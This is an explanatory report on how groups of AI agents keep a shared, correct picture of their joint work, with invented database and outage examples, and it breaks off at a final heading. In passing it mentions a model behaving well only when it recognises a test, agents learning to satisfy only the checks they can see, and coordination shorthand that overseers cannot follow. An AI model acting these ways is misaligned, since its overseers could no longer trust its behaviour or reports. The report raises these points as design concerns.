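# Shared situational awareness in groups of AI agents, and how visible reasoning and information flow could support it

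## What it means for a group of AI agents to share situational awareness

Situational awareness is an understanding of what is going on around you that is good enough to act on. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, began studying it in pilots in the 1980s and later extended the idea to crews, control rooms and command posts. It also applies to groups of AI agents. An AI agent is a system, usually built on a large language model, that chooses and carries out actions over many steps. A group of agents shares situational awareness when its members have the same correct understanding of the facts their joint work depends on, including what the other members are doing and intend to do next.

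A group can lack shared situational awareness even when its members together know all the relevant facts. *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004) retells the case of a flight from Dallas/Fort Worth to Miami. The airline's dispatcher saw a line of thunderstorms on the route and, with the captain's agreement, sent the aircraft around it. He got approval from the control centre then in charge and turned to his other flights, about thirty of them. The next control centre rejected the change and put the aircraft back on its original route. The captain accepted this, assuming the new controller knew about the storms. The controller had incomplete weather data for that area and was busy with north–south traffic along the Florida coast. The dispatcher could have explained the change, but he thought the matter was closed. The original route trapped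 the aircraft south of the storms, where it circled until fuel ran low. The crew then flew through the storms to reach Miami, the only usable airfield in the area.

That sequence requires only several decision-makers who have different information and are each wrong about what the others know. They don't have to be human, and language-model agents can easily end up in that position.

### What an agent knows

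A language model on its own takes in text and produces more text. An agent is a model placed in a loop. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of systems with several agents, describes a loop in which the agent retrieves relevant material from memory, reasons about it, makes a plan and calls tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs code. The results of those calls feed into the next round. *Guided Collaboration in Heterogeneous LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) represents an agent with four symbols, (*M*, *S*, *A*, *π*), which stand for the model, its current internal state, the actions open to it, and the policy that picks an action given the state.

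At each step the model works from its context window, the stretch of text it can read at once. The window usually holds standing instructions, the task, messages from people or other agents, the results of earlier tool calls and whatever the model has written so far. Its length is limited, so on a long job the surrounding software drops or condenses older material. The model's only other source of information is what training stored in its parameters, and training ended before the job began. If another agent changed a file ten minutes ago, the model can't take that into account until text about the change enters its window.

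Two copies of one model therefore have the same *M* and can differ completely in *S*. Their shared general knowledge helps, but one may have read this morning's error log when the other hasn't. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026) also distinguishes each agent's local state from the state of the whole system, which includes task progress, resource status and failure records. The system can have a record of a failure that no agent has read.

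An invented example will serve for most of what follows. Three copies of one model are moving an online shop's customer records to a new database. One copies the records, one tests the new database, and one deletes the old database at noon if all is well. The copying agent's log shows that a batch failed. The testing agent runs its tests on the records that did arrive, and the tests pass. The deleting agent reads "tests passed" and deletes the old database, along with the only copy of the missing records. Each agent acted reasonably on what its window held. (Psychologists study a close relative of this situation with hidden-profile tasks, group decisions in which the facts everyone has favour a wrong option and the facts held singly reveal the right one.)

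### Individual, team and shared awareness

Mica Endsley published the standard definition of situational awareness in 1988. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) describes its three levels. Perception means picking up the relevant elements of the situation, as when the copying agent reads in the log that batch 41 failed. Comprehension means understanding their significance, in this case that the customers in batch 41 now exist only in the old database. Projection means predicting what will happen next, here that those customers' records will be gone if the deletion goes ahead at noon.

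An agent can stop at any of these levels. If it reads the log line but treats it as a routine warning, it has perceived the failure without comprehending it. Someone who later searched its context would find the line and might wrongly conclude that the agent was aware of the problem.

There is decent evidence that awareness in this sense matters for results. The National Academies committee cites a 2021 meta-analysis by Endsley that found 47 studies, in fields such as military aviation, in which situational awareness predicted performance. However, a count of the studies that found this link doesn't show how often other studies failed to find it.

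In AI safety, "situational awareness" usually means a model's knowledge about itself and its circumstances, such as that it is a language model, that a company trained it, or that it may be under test. Researchers worry about this because a model that recognises a test could behave well only during the test. In this report, the phrase means awareness of the task and the other agents. The database agents could have plenty of this awareness without knowing what they are, and a model that knows a lot about itself could still miss batch 41. The National Academies committee also uses the term "AI self-awareness", but only to mean a system's ability to track its own performance and capabilities. The two uses of "situational awareness" overlap when one agent tells another "this is probably a test", and the people in charge would want to know if that had happened.

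The two definitions of situational awareness (SA) for groups both come from Endsley. Team SA is the degree to which "every team member has the SA required for his or her ...". Shared SA is the degree to which members "possess the same SA on shared SA requirements", which are the facts that more than one member needs.

A group can have full shared awareness without full team awareness. Suppose all three database agents know that the copying went perfectly, that the tests passed and that deletion is due at noon. They agree, and are right, about everything they all need to know. But on this server the delete command also wipes the backups, and the deleting agent, the only one that needs to know this, doesn't. Because of this gap in team awareness, the shop may lose its backups.

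The reverse happens if an ordinary program sits between the agents and keeps the old database locked until the record counts match. The deleting agent then needs to know only how to run its command safely once the lock opens. Team awareness is complete because every agent knows what its own job requires, but the three have hardly any knowledge in common. This is possible only because the lock removed the overlap between their jobs. Where two jobs do overlap, an agent that lacks a fact both jobs need has neither the knowledge its own job requires nor the knowledge it should share with the other agent. Redesigning the jobs can therefore take less work than getting every agent to understand the same thing, and still prevent a disaster.

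The word "same" in the second definition is also a potential problem, because agents can have the same picture and all be wrong. For example, all three agents might believe the copy succeeded when it did not. Saner (2009), which measured shared awareness in a simulated military rescue exercise, treats accuracy and similarity separately. This distinction seems especially important for copies of one model, because agents with the same training may well misread a log line in the same way, which would make their agreement weak evidence that they are right.

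### Awareness as a property of the whole system

*Distributed situation awareness in dynamic systems* (Stanton, Stewart and colleagues, 2006) disputes that sharing should be the goal. It holds that awareness belongs to the system as a whole and that the system's members need compatible understandings, which may be very different from one another. In its example of a fire, a handheld gas analyser detects toxic gas, compares the level with a threshold and signals a hazard. The fire-fighter carrying it reads the meter, concludes that he is at risk and decides to leave the building. The incident commander sees him pause in a doorway, infers that gas endangers the crew and switches to a defensive response. The crew gets out even though the three hold quite different information about the scene and have exchanged almost nothing in words.

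On this view, a gas analyser has some situational awareness, in the sense that it holds information relevant to the context. A later review by Stanton, Salmon and colleagues, *State-of-Science*, describes attributing awareness to technology as particularly controversial. The idea sounds much less strange when the technology is a language-model agent that reads logs and makes plans.

If awareness belongs to the system, the connections between members matter more than what any one member knows. Stanton and colleagues make this point and add that each member needs "meta-SA", an understanding of who is likely to know what, so that it can find the facts it needs and offer facts to others who need them.

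They applied the idea to a simulated operations room of a Type 23 frigate at a Royal Navy school. They used observations of the crew and interviews with an expert to draw up a network of sixty-four "knowledge objects", such as threat, radar and intent. Twelve of these had five or more links to others. The crew used five of the twelve to identify targets and ten to engage targets, and no phase used all twelve. Most of the information passed through two officers. *Distributed situation awareness in command and control* (2006), a case study of energy distribution, likewise found that the agents involved had "disparate but complementary" levels of awareness.

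These studies convincingly describe how working systems divide up knowledge, but they do not show that a crew that shared more knowledge would have done worse. Stanton and colleagues propose that additional communication can impede awareness by bringing up knowledge the task does not need, delaying action and putting the wrong emphasis on some links, but they offer this as a theory that still needs evidence.

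In *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings*, Endsley (2015) replied that the criticisms of her model rest on misreadings. The reply has some merit, since her definition of team awareness already lets members know different things. An obvious objection to the distributed view is that a fact held somewhere in the system may be useless if the member who needs it doesn't have it, a point the National Academies committee makes in its discussion of team awareness. The Miami flight's "system" contained an accurate storm warning the whole time. A defender of the distributed view can answer that the warning never crossed the link to the second controller, and that the theory is meant to help people find such broken links.

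Both sides want the deleting agent to learn about batch 41, and neither wants every agent to learn everything, so they disagree less than the argument suggests. They differ over whether to check each member's understanding against the truth or to examine the information passing between members. Stanton, Salmon and colleagues recommend choosing the approach that suits the problem. They say the individual models assume a ground truth and an expert standard to judge by, which suits scripted work such as a pilot's pre-flight checks. A database migration is close to that, since the record counts either match or they don't. The assumption is less safe for agents on an open-ended research project.

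A designer who takes the shared view would list the facts that several agents need, give every agent the same current version, and question the agents to check that they have understood. The agent teams in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, have a component of this kind. *Mesh Memory Protocol* (2026) describes them as coordinating through a common task list, which shows task dependencies and who has claimed each task, and a mailbox for free-text messages. A designer who takes the distributed view would focus on routes and directories, so that each fact can reach the agent that needs it and each agent knows whom to ask.

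Experience with language-model agents so far counts against the crudest form of sharing, in which every agent reads everything. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) reports that shared memory reduced duplicated work and helped agents hand over roles, but that naive global sharing brought clutter, agents competing to write to the same place, and no control over which agents could read what. A worse problem is that errors can spread. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), on agents that sort security alerts, cites studies in which agents conformed to earlier answers and an early error spread through the state they all read. Together, these findings favour a small core of facts that every agent holds, with the rest left where it is and some record of which agents have it. How small the core can be will vary with the task and has to be tested.

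### Common ground

The study of conversation gives the best account of how a group loses its shared understanding in the middle of a job, which neither view covers in much detail. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) starts with two pianists playing a duet, who must agree on the piece and also on when to come in and how loudly to play. They cannot begin without common ground, meaning mutual knowledge, beliefs and assumptions. Common ground is less strict than common knowledge in logic, which requires that everyone knows a fact, knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

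Klein and colleagues extended the idea of common ground from conversation to joint work in general. They stress that it is a process in which people keep testing, updating and repairing their mutual understanding, because it constantly erodes as each party sees different things. The process depends on what they call the Basic Compact, a usually unspoken agreement to keep one's actions predictable, to repair misunderstandings and to tell the others before dropping out.

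They also describe a failure that recurred in the incidents they studied. Party A believes that party B knows something, but B does not know it and does not realize that it should. B therefore never asks, and A takes the silence as confirmation. A then interprets everything B does based on this mistaken belief, and their understandings of the situation diverge further until something surprising happens. The captain and the second controller on the Miami flight fit this pattern exactly, and the database agents fit it too if the copying agent reported the failed batch in its log and assumed that anyone about to delete things would look there.

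Part of the trouble is that a sender can infer too much from having sent a message. Klein and colleagues, following Clark, describe four levels of response: the recipient attends to the message, perceives its contents, understands it, and acts on it. It is mostly safe to infer a lower level from a higher one, since a recipient that acts on a message has presumably read it, but the reverse is risky. A delivery receipt from an agent's mailbox proves at most that the agent attended to the message.

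Asking can also fail if the question is vague. In a flight simulator, researchers presented a crew with a leak in one wing's fuel tank. The captain suspected a faulty gauge, reasoned that a real leak would unbalance the aircraft, and asked the first officer, who was flying, "Are you having any trouble?" The first officer said no. He was working hard to hold the unbalanced aircraft level, but he was managing it, and he assumed the others already knew about the leak. The crew took another ten minutes to confirm the leak. An AI agent that answers "no problems" to a general status request may likewise be honest but leave out what the asker needs to know.

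Klein and colleagues doubt that having recipients report back works in general, because people tend to report what they are unsure about and not the mistaken beliefs they are sure of. They have more confidence in explaining the purpose of a request. If an agent is told only "Delete the old database at noon if tests pass", nothing in the instruction helps it notice that customers are missing from the new one. "Delete it once every customer is safely in the new one" gives it a reason to ask how many customers arrived.

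The National Academies committee notes that some researchers found the methods of common ground hard to apply and short of measures, and that research on shared situational awareness has well-developed measures. It is therefore sensible to use common ground to think about how understanding breaks down, and shared situational awareness to measure whether it has.

### The two audiences of observability

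Observability is how much an outsider can know about an agent's state, reasoning and inputs. These outsiders are the other agents, who need to see enough of a teammate to fit their own actions around it, and overseers, the people or monitoring systems responsible for noticing and correcting what the group does. The National Academies committee calls human awareness of an AI system's status, performance and information critical for effective oversight.

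Klein and colleagues recount a simulator study of cockpit automation that shows what overseers lose without shared situational awareness. Pilots entered a set of altitude limits for their approach, and then a controller switched them to the parallel runway. When they entered the new runway, the software accepted it and deleted the limits, and the only sign was that two indications vanished from the display. Of 18 experienced pilots, 4 never noticed or understood what had happened. The other 14 noticed at some point, but 12 of them were too late to stop the aircraft from breaking the limits.

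The same record often serves both audiences. A clear note that batch 41 failed helps the deleting agent and the shop's engineers alike. But the two audiences can need different things, and this can get worse as a team works better together. Klein and colleagues describe an operation during which a senior anaesthetist returned to the theatre, looked at the monitors and said, "Nice and tachycardic." The junior replied that it was better than "nice and bradycardic". In those two remarks they told each other that the patient's heart had slowed dangerously, that the treatment had overshot and made it beat too fast, and that too fast was the safer error in this kind of surgery. Anyone in the room without their training would have learned nothing. Common ground lets a team abbreviate in ways that observers can't follow. Agents that learn to coordinate in shorthand would be more efficient but harder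 to supervise.

The needs of agents and people also conflict over the volume of information. Agents need particular updates at the moment they become relevant, many times an hour or a minute, which is faster than people can read. The National Academies committee discusses "on-the-loop" oversight, in which the human is expected to switch the automation off or change its behaviour from outside, but not to step in before an error occurs. That person needs a short, selective account. If the agents write it themselves, it will contain their misunderstandings.

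Overseers sometimes need to see information that should be kept from the agents. An overseer investigating a wrong decision wants every agent's full reasoning, but given the reports of conformity, the agents may do better if they form their judgements without reading each other's. There is also a case for hiding an overseer's checks from the agents, because an agent that can see a check may learn to satisfy only that check. Some designs also routinely hide information from the agents. For example, *Mesh Memory Protocol* describes Google's Agent-to-Agent Protocol as defining "opaque" delegation between agents. An overseer who sees only what the delegating agent sees will miss the same information.

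### What carries over from human teams

Most of the evidence so far comes from people. The National Academies committee finds that models of awareness in human teams "may be leveraged" for teams of humans and AI systems, but this is a judgement about where to start, not an experimental result. Groups made up only of AI agents differ even more from the human teams these models describe.

The ideas that transfer best to AI agents are those that assume the least about the minds involved. Asking which job needs which fact makes sense for any division of labour. Silence can be mistaken for knowledge in any group whose members have different information and tend to guess what the others know. Coordination takes time or effort in any medium, whether in waiting, in messages or in work done after the plan has changed. Even the Basic Compact has a software version. Klein and colleagues reported in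 2004 that programmers had built general-purpose models of teamwork in which the other agents are notified when one of them fails.

They were pessimistic about anything richer between machines and people. Their example was a navigation website that could find the fastest or shortest route but not the least confusing one. A current language model can make a fair attempt at that, but the underlying worry remains. People in a team generally feel bound to speak up before they abandon a task, while an agent told to speak up will do so only as reliably as it follows instructions in general. Prompts may help somewhat. *Mesh Memory Protocol* cites a 2025 result by Riedl in which personas and instructions to reflect moved groups of agents from a mere aggregate towards real coordination.

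Other parts of the account of human situational awareness may not hold for agents, so builders should test them before relying on them. A captain who understands at ten o'clock that there are storms ahead will normally still understand it at eleven, but an agent may lose that understanding if the software condenses its context in between. Researchers also learn a lot about people's awareness by asking them, whereas a model's written account of its reasoning may not reflect what produced its action.

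People guess what a colleague is thinking by consulting their own thinking, but Klein and colleagues point out that they usually can't do this with a machine. Two copies of one model might be unusually able to do this, and so find each other easy to predict, but they might also have the same blind spots. Klein and colleagues also say that differences in background can improve a human team's work, because members have to reconcile their different understandings. Three copies of one model reading the same context have very few differences in understanding to reconcile.

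## Deciding which facts the agents must hold in common

Sharing everything with every agent works badly, so whoever builds the group has to choose a small core of facts for all of them to hold. It is best to start from the agents' decisions. A fact that could never change what an agent does only clutters that agent's context window, however much it matters to another agent. The procedure has four steps:

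1. List the decisions that each agent makes.
2. Under each decision, list the facts it depends on, at the levels of perception, comprehension and projection.
3. Mark every fact that appears under more than one agent.
4. For each marked fact, set how old a copy may be before an agent must stop relying on it, and name the source that settles disagreements.

### An invented outage team

A hypothetical team of four agents handles outages for an online payment service. A log agent reads error messages and measurements. A deployment agent releases new versions of the software and can roll back to the previous version. A database agent changes the database's layout. A coordinator decides whether to roll back.

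At 14:00 the database agent adds a column that version 52 of the software will use. At 14:02 the deployment agent releases version 52, and by 14:06 one payment in twelve is failing. Version 51 depends on an older column, which the database agent plans to delete at 14:30.

The coordinator has to perceive that payments are failing and that version 52 is in service. It has to comprehend that version 52 is causing the failures, as opposed to the bank at the other end, and that version 51 can still work with the database. It also has to project that a rollback after 14:30 would make things worse, because version 51 would find its column gone. Going through the other agents' decisions in the same way gives this table:

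| Fact | Log | Deployment | Database | Coordinator | Oldest usable copy | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of payments failing | ✓ | | | ✓ | 1 minute | Monitoring system |
| Cause of the failures | ✓ | | | ✓ | Until new evidence arrives | None; the coordinator judges |
| Version in service | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | Re-read before acting | Deployment system |
| Whether version 51 works with the database | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | Since the last layout change | Database agent's test |
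| When the old column goes | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | Re-read before acting | Database agent's schedule |
| Whether a rollback is under way | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | Re-read before acting | Deployment system |
| Full text of error messages | ✓ | | | | Not shared | – |

The time of the deletion is the easiest row to forget. Failing payments show up on any dashboard, but the deletion is still only planned, so the other agents won't learn of it unless the database agent writes it down.

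The column for authority follows *Turn-Taking and Coordination in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems for Real-Time Applications* (Hildebrandt, 2026), which presents a design for a group of agents that support the staff of a nuclear power plant. An alarm agent has authority over the alarm query it has just run, but not over what caused the alarm. A procedure agent can quote the conditions for starting a procedure, but it may not claim that the plant meets them unless someone has checked the current readings. The paper argues for this design without experimental evidence, but the distinction is still worth copying because language models tend to write guesses and readings in the same confident tone.

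The procedure covers only the decisions that the builder thought of. If a routine clean-up script deleted the column and nobody counted that as a decision, the table would have no row for it, and the coordinator might order a rollback at 14:31. Checking the table against past outages should catch some of these gaps. When agents choose their own subtasks, someone will have to redo the table as the work goes on.

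### How old a copy can be

Hildebrandt points out that an agent's answer can be well reasoned but out of date, because the situation may change while the agent is writing it.

It is easy to estimate how often this will happen. Suppose a fact changes at random, once every 10 minutes on average, and its source broadcasts the current value every 5 minutes. Suppose also that a change never brings back an old value. If a change is equally likely at every moment, the chance that none has happened in the *a* minutes since the last broadcast is e^(−*a*/10), where e is about 2.718. A copy of age *a* is therefore out of date with probability 1 − e^(−*a*/10). Just before the next broadcast, *a* is 5:

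1 − e^(−0.5) = 1 − 0.607 = 0.393, or about 39%.

An agent that looks at its copy at a random moment will find it somewhere between 0 and 5 minutes old, with every age equally likely. The chance that the copy is still right is the average of e^(−*a*/10) over those ages:

(1/5) ∫₀⁵ e^(−*a*/10) d*a* = (10/5) × (1 − e^(−0.5)) = 2 × 0.393 = 0.787.

So the copy is out of date about 21% of the time.

That figure is for a single fact at the moment of reading. If the agent then works for 2 minutes before it acts, the chance that its copy is wrong when it acts rises to 36% (1 − 0.787 × e^(−0.2)). If a decision depends on three such facts, which change independently and arrive in the same broadcast, there is a 48% chance that at least one is already out of date when the agent reads them. Versions, error rates and plans all change fastest during an outage, so a rate of change measured over a quiet week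 would be too low.

Broadcasting every minute would cut the 21% to about 5%, but nine in ten of those messages would repeat what the agents already had. For a fact such as the version in service, it is more efficient for the deployment agent to look it up immediately before acting. Hildebrandt also proposes a timestamp on every tool result, a freshness threshold for each reading and a way to cancel answers that later events have made outdated.

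### Agents that overwrite each other

Outdated copies do more damage when agents write as well as read. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) gave programming work to teams of one to five agents. Each team used a single model, either Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2. The teams built a library of mathematical functions, analysed simulated data or wrote code to draw a picture. Each job had twenty subtasks, each with its own tests. In one experiment the researchers assigned the subtasks in advance, and in the other the agents claimed subtasks and discussed their choices with teammates.

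The agents that organised themselves often edited the same file at once and silently overwrote each other's work. They also replaced files that a teammate had written in an earlier round, and started on functions before anyone had written the code those functions depended on. Their teams had a median of 19 failed tests, compared with 4 for teams with assigned work. A typical self-organised team also took longer than one agent working alone, with a median speedup of 0.88, compared with 1.36 for teams with assigned work.

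Even with perfect coordination, speed would have been limited. By Amdahl's law, a result from parallel computing, *s* workers can speed up a job by a factor of at most 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*), where *p* is the share of the work that can run in parallel. Five agents can therefore work at most 3.6 times as fast as one when *p* is 90%, and 1.2 times as fast when it is 20%. Mieczkowski and colleagues found that teams with assigned work generally stayed below the limit. On the most sequential jobs, these teams used on average 5.8 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) as a single agent and worked 1.13 times as fast.

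The self-organised teams sent far more messages and still had more conflicts, so talking was evidently not enough. The experiment can't show how much of the trouble came from stale information, because it had no self-organised team with better information for comparison. An agent may overwrite a file because its copy is old or because it never looked. The results do support removing overlaps between jobs where possible. Assigning the work in advance served the same purpose for these teams as the lock on the old database in the invented migration. The drawback is that nobody picks up a slow agent's work. The median wait for the slowest teammate was 2.64 seconds per round with assigned work and 1.42 seconds without it.

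### Work that needs no waiting

Some shared work needs neither a lock nor an assignment. The CALM theorem ("consistency as logical monotonicity") identifies which work this is, and *Keeping CALM* (Hellerstein and Alvaro, 2019) explains it for programmers. A program *P* is monotonic if extra input can only add to its output, so that whenever input *S* is part of input *T*, *P*(*S*) is part of *P*(*T*). According to the theorem, a program can run across several machines without coordination and still give a consistent result if and only if it is monotonic. "Consistent" here means that the outcome does not depend on the order or timing of messages. "Coordination" means messages that the machines would have to exchange even if one of them held all the data.

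Hellerstein and Alvaro compare deadlock detection with garbage collection when the work is spread across several machines. A deadlock occurs when database transactions wait for each other in a circle. Each machine has information about only some of the waiting, so the machines share what they have. The first to find a circle can report a deadlock at once, because no later information can undo the circle. Garbage collection means deleting data that nothing refers to any more. A machine that has found no reference to an item can't safely delete it, because the next message may reveal one. It must first check with all the other machines to make sure it has all the information.

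The outage team faces both kinds of question. One report of a failure is enough to settle "Has any payment failed since 14:02?" for good. "Does anything still use the old column?" is like garbage collection, because the database agent can hear "no" from nine services and still be wrong if the tenth uses it.

Programmers can sometimes redesign work to make it monotonic. For example, an online shopping cart can handle deletions if every server keeps one growing list of added items and another of deleted ones. All the servers then end up with the same cart. Checkout is harder, because a server may process it before some of the changes have arrived. Hellerstein and Alvaro describe sending a list of every earlier change with the checkout, so that each server can wait for any it is missing. An order to roll back could likewise list the reports it is based on, and the deployment agent could hold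 the order until it had read them all.

*Complete CALM* (Hellerstein, 2026) extends the theorem to tasks with several acceptable outcomes and identifies the steps that need coordination as commitments, which are irrevocable decisions that rule out something still possible. In its example, three voters choose between two candidates, *a* and *b*. After two votes for *a*, a machine can safely announce the winner, since the third vote can't change it. After one vote each, it can announce "no majority yet", because any later result is compatible with that. But if "no majority" counts as a final result, the machine has to close the polls before announcing it. In the database migration, the deleting agent treated "tests passed" as a final result while records were still missing.

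Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 5*, applies the theorem to language-model agents that share a notebook. Agents that only append entries end up with the same notebook even without coordinating, but those that change or retract entries need locks or something similar. He wrote that nobody had yet made this connection formally in the literature on language models.

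It's a good rule of thumb, but it guarantees only that the agents end up with the same entries, and a language model may react differently depending on the order it reads them in. Appending also preserves mistakes. If the log agent writes that the bank is down and later adds a correction, an agent that has seen only the first entry will act on it. No agent can be sure that an entry still holds until it has received every entry, because one it hasn't seen may be a correction.

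### Why acknowledgements never settle the matter

Now suppose the database agent has already deleted the old column, and version 52 works only with the new layout and version 51 only with the old one. To roll back, the database agent and the deployment agent would have to switch at the same moment, so each has to know something about what the other knows.

*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) ranks the ways a group can know a fact. The weakest is distributed knowledge, which means that someone could work out the fact by combining what all the members know. If the log agent knows that failures began at 14:02 and the deployment agent knows that version 52 went live at 14:02, the team has distributed knowledge of the coincidence, though no agent is aware of it. At the next level, at least one member knows the fact. Then everyone knows it, then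 everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on up to common knowledge, the strongest.

The higher levels can matter in practice. In a well-known puzzle, two children have mud on their foreheads, and each sees the other's mud but not their own, so both already know that at least one of them is muddy. Their father says this aloud to them both, then asks whether either can prove that their own forehead is muddy. Both say no. Each now realises that the other would have said yes on seeing a clean forehead, so when he asks again, both say yes. If he had told each child privately, without the other noticing, neither could have worked it out. Similarly, agents can infer more from a message when they all see it go to everyone than when each receives it privately.

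Halpern and Moses prove that guaranteed joint action requires common knowledge. They use the coordinated-attack problem, which Jim Gray formulated in 1978. Two generals on separate hills will win if they attack together and lose if either attacks alone, and they can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture. *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (2026) describes this as the first problem in distributed computing to be proved unsolvable.

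General A sends a message proposing to attack at dawn, and it arrives. A doesn't know that it arrived and won't attack without knowing, so B sends back an acknowledgement. When that arrives, A knows that B has the plan, but B doesn't know that A knows. As far as B can tell, the enemy may have caught the messenger, in which case A won't attack. B therefore needs A to acknowledge the acknowledgement, but then A doesn't know whether that message arrived. Each delivery adds one level of knowledge but leaves the latest sender unsure whether the message got through.

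The proof is by induction on the number of messages delivered before the attack. If none are delivered, B has never heard of the plan, so the generals can't attack together. Now suppose some procedure works with *k* + 1 delivered messages. The general who sent the last one attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the procedure guarantees that both attack or neither does, the other general must attack even if that message never arrives, so *k* messages would have been enough. Repeating the argument reduces the number to zero, which cannot work. Therefore no finite number of acknowledgements is enough, even if every messenger gets through.

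Even reliable delivery doesn't guarantee common knowledge if its timing is uncertain. Halpern and Moses consider a message that arrives either immediately or after exactly ε seconds. Each further level of "A knows that B knows" takes another ε seconds, so the two agents never reach common knowledge.

Agents can usually manage with less. If they share a clock and every message is sure to arrive within a minute, a message stamped 14:40 becomes common knowledge at 14:41. If they only need to act within a few seconds of each other, a broadcast that reaches everyone within that time is enough. Distributed databases accept a similar short window when several sites commit the same transaction.

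Halpern and Moses show that when messages can be lost, no procedure can guarantee even that the second general will eventually follow the first. A procedure can still make this very likely. Suppose A sends five messengers, each with a one-in-ten chance of capture, and attacks regardless. If the captures are independent, the enemy captures all five, and B fails to hear of the plan, only once in 100,000 times. But failures may not be independent. For example, if an agent has crashed, all five messages sent to it will go unread.

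It is often better to redesign the rollback so that nothing has to happen at the same time. The database agent can restore the old column alongside the new one, so that both versions work, and then tell the deployment agent to go ahead. One message is now enough, and if it gets lost, the deployment agent waits and asks again. Payments keep failing in the meantime, but the rollback doesn't make anything worse.

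### What a summary loses

The coordinator will probably read the log agent's summary instead of the logs, and a summary can't contain more information about the outage than the logs do. Anyone with the logs could write the same summary and act on it, so the best decision available from the logs is at least as good as the best one available from the summary. The log agent can add general knowledge, such as the meaning of an error code, but a coordinator running on the same model has that knowledge too.

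Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, extend this argument to whole networks of agents that pass work along. If no new information enters, the network cannot beat an ideal decision-maker that sees everything the agents saw. They also measure the loss for a decision-maker that states probabilities and is penalised by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the truth. The expected loss from reading a summary *M* in place of the original *H* is then the conditional mutual information I(*Y*; *H* | *M*), which is how much *H* would still reveal about the true answer *Y* to a reader who already had *M*. When agents summarise summaries, the losses from each stage add up, and none is negative.

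Suppose the two possible causes of the failures are equally likely, and the logs identify the right one by showing whether the failures began before or after the release. If a summary reads "failures since about 2 p.m.", the coordinator still has no reason to favor either cause. The summary has lost exactly one bit of information, which later agents can't recover by reasoning alone. They need to go back to the logs or find new evidence.

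Ao and colleagues conclude that a tool result or an executable test can raise the limit on a team's reliability, but planners, critics and reviewers that reread the same material do not. They add that a fair comparison between team designs has to give each the same information, since otherwise a team may do better because it had more of it.

One test of the argument used 200 multiple-choice questions with four options each. GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, got 90.7% right when it read the questions itself. In the relays, only the first agent saw the question, and accuracy fell to 41.2% with two agents, 43.5% with three and 22.5% with five, which is slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. A sensible handover would probably lose less accuracy than this. In the three-agent relay, the first agent was told to analyse the question without answering it, and the second had to reason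 about options that the first might not have repeated. On a set of 50 questions, a three-agent relay scored 75.2% when the agents passed on four probabilities and 58.1% when they passed on prose. But using probabilities also changed the first agent's job, because it now had to estimate the answer.

The mathematics compares a team with an ideal reader, and a real model falls short of that. A coordinator with 4,000 lines of logs in its window may overlook the one that matters, so it may decide better from a good half-page summary. The summary should omit only facts that have no bearing on the decision, and the table of facts shows which ones do. At a minimum, the log agent's summary should give the share of payments failing, the evidence about the cause and the time of each reading. Hildebrandt would also keep open questions, unresolved disagreements and references to sources, and would separate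 observations from interpretations and recommendations. The references are especially useful because a coordinator in doubt can follow them to the log lines and recover what the summary left out.

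## Testing whether the agents understand the situation alike

The table of facts for the outage team lists what its agents should all know. To check whether they do, a builder can question them, give them a problem they can solve only by pooling their knowledge, or infer what they know from their messages and actions.

### Asking the agents

Mica Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) is the best-known way to question people about a situation. Researchers put people in a simulator, freeze it at random moments and ask them what is going on. They then compare the answers with the true state of the simulation. Freezing the simulator is harder than asking afterwards, but it lets researchers question people before they forget some of what they knew and reconstruct the rest.

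Endsley found in two studies that the interruptions did not disturb people's normal behaviour and that limits of memory did not spoil their answers. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of fourteen earlier reviews, found that SAGAT had some of the most extensive evidence of validity, though it can be awkward to use. The National Academies committee cites several studies in which shared awareness predicted how well a team performed.

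Software agents are much easier to pause than people. The program running them can copy every agent's context window at the same moment, question the copies and delete them. The original agents continue with no trace of the questions in their context windows. The tester can also ask ten copies of one agent the same question to see whether its answer is stable.

The questions should not give away their answers. A tester could ask "Which database changes are still to come, and when?" rather than "Do you know that the old column will be dropped at 14:30?" The tester must also decide whether the copies may use tools. Answers given without tools show what each agent already has in its context window, while answers given with tools show whether it knows where to look. Knowing where to look is enough for a fact such as the version in service, which the agents should re-read before acting anyway.

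Suppose the tester questions the log agent and the coordinator about the four facts that both of them need:

| Fact | Truth | Log agent's answer | Coordinator's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of payments failing | One in twelve | One in twelve | One in twelve |
| Version in service | 52 | 52 | 52 |
| Cause of the failures | Version 52 | The bank | The bank |
| Whether a rollback is under way | No | Yes | No |

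Let *a*ₖ and *b*ₖ be the two agents' answers about fact *k*, and *t*ₖ the truth. Agreement is the share of the facts for which *a*ₖ = *b*ₖ. Shared correctness is the share for which *a*ₖ = *b*ₖ = *t*ₖ. The two agents are both right about two facts, share one error and differ on one, so:

agreement = 3/4 = 75%

shared correctness = 2/4 = 50%

The difference of 25 percentage points between the scores is the share of facts that both agents get wrong in the same way. These errors are the hardest for the team to catch. The disagreement about the rollback will probably come out as soon as the two agents discuss it, but neither has reason to question the other's view that the bank is at fault. A tester who reported only agreement would count that shared mistake as a success.

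For the whole team, the tester can average the scores over all pairs of agents, counting only the facts that both agents in a pair need. The tester should also score each agent separately on the facts in its own column of the table, to measure team awareness. Averages treat all facts as equally important, so reading the individual answers helps too. Questions with few possible answers also inflate agreement, because two agents that guess at random will agree on about half of yes-or-no questions.

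Since the questions come from the table of facts, they will also miss anything that the table leaves out.

### Whether the answers match the actions

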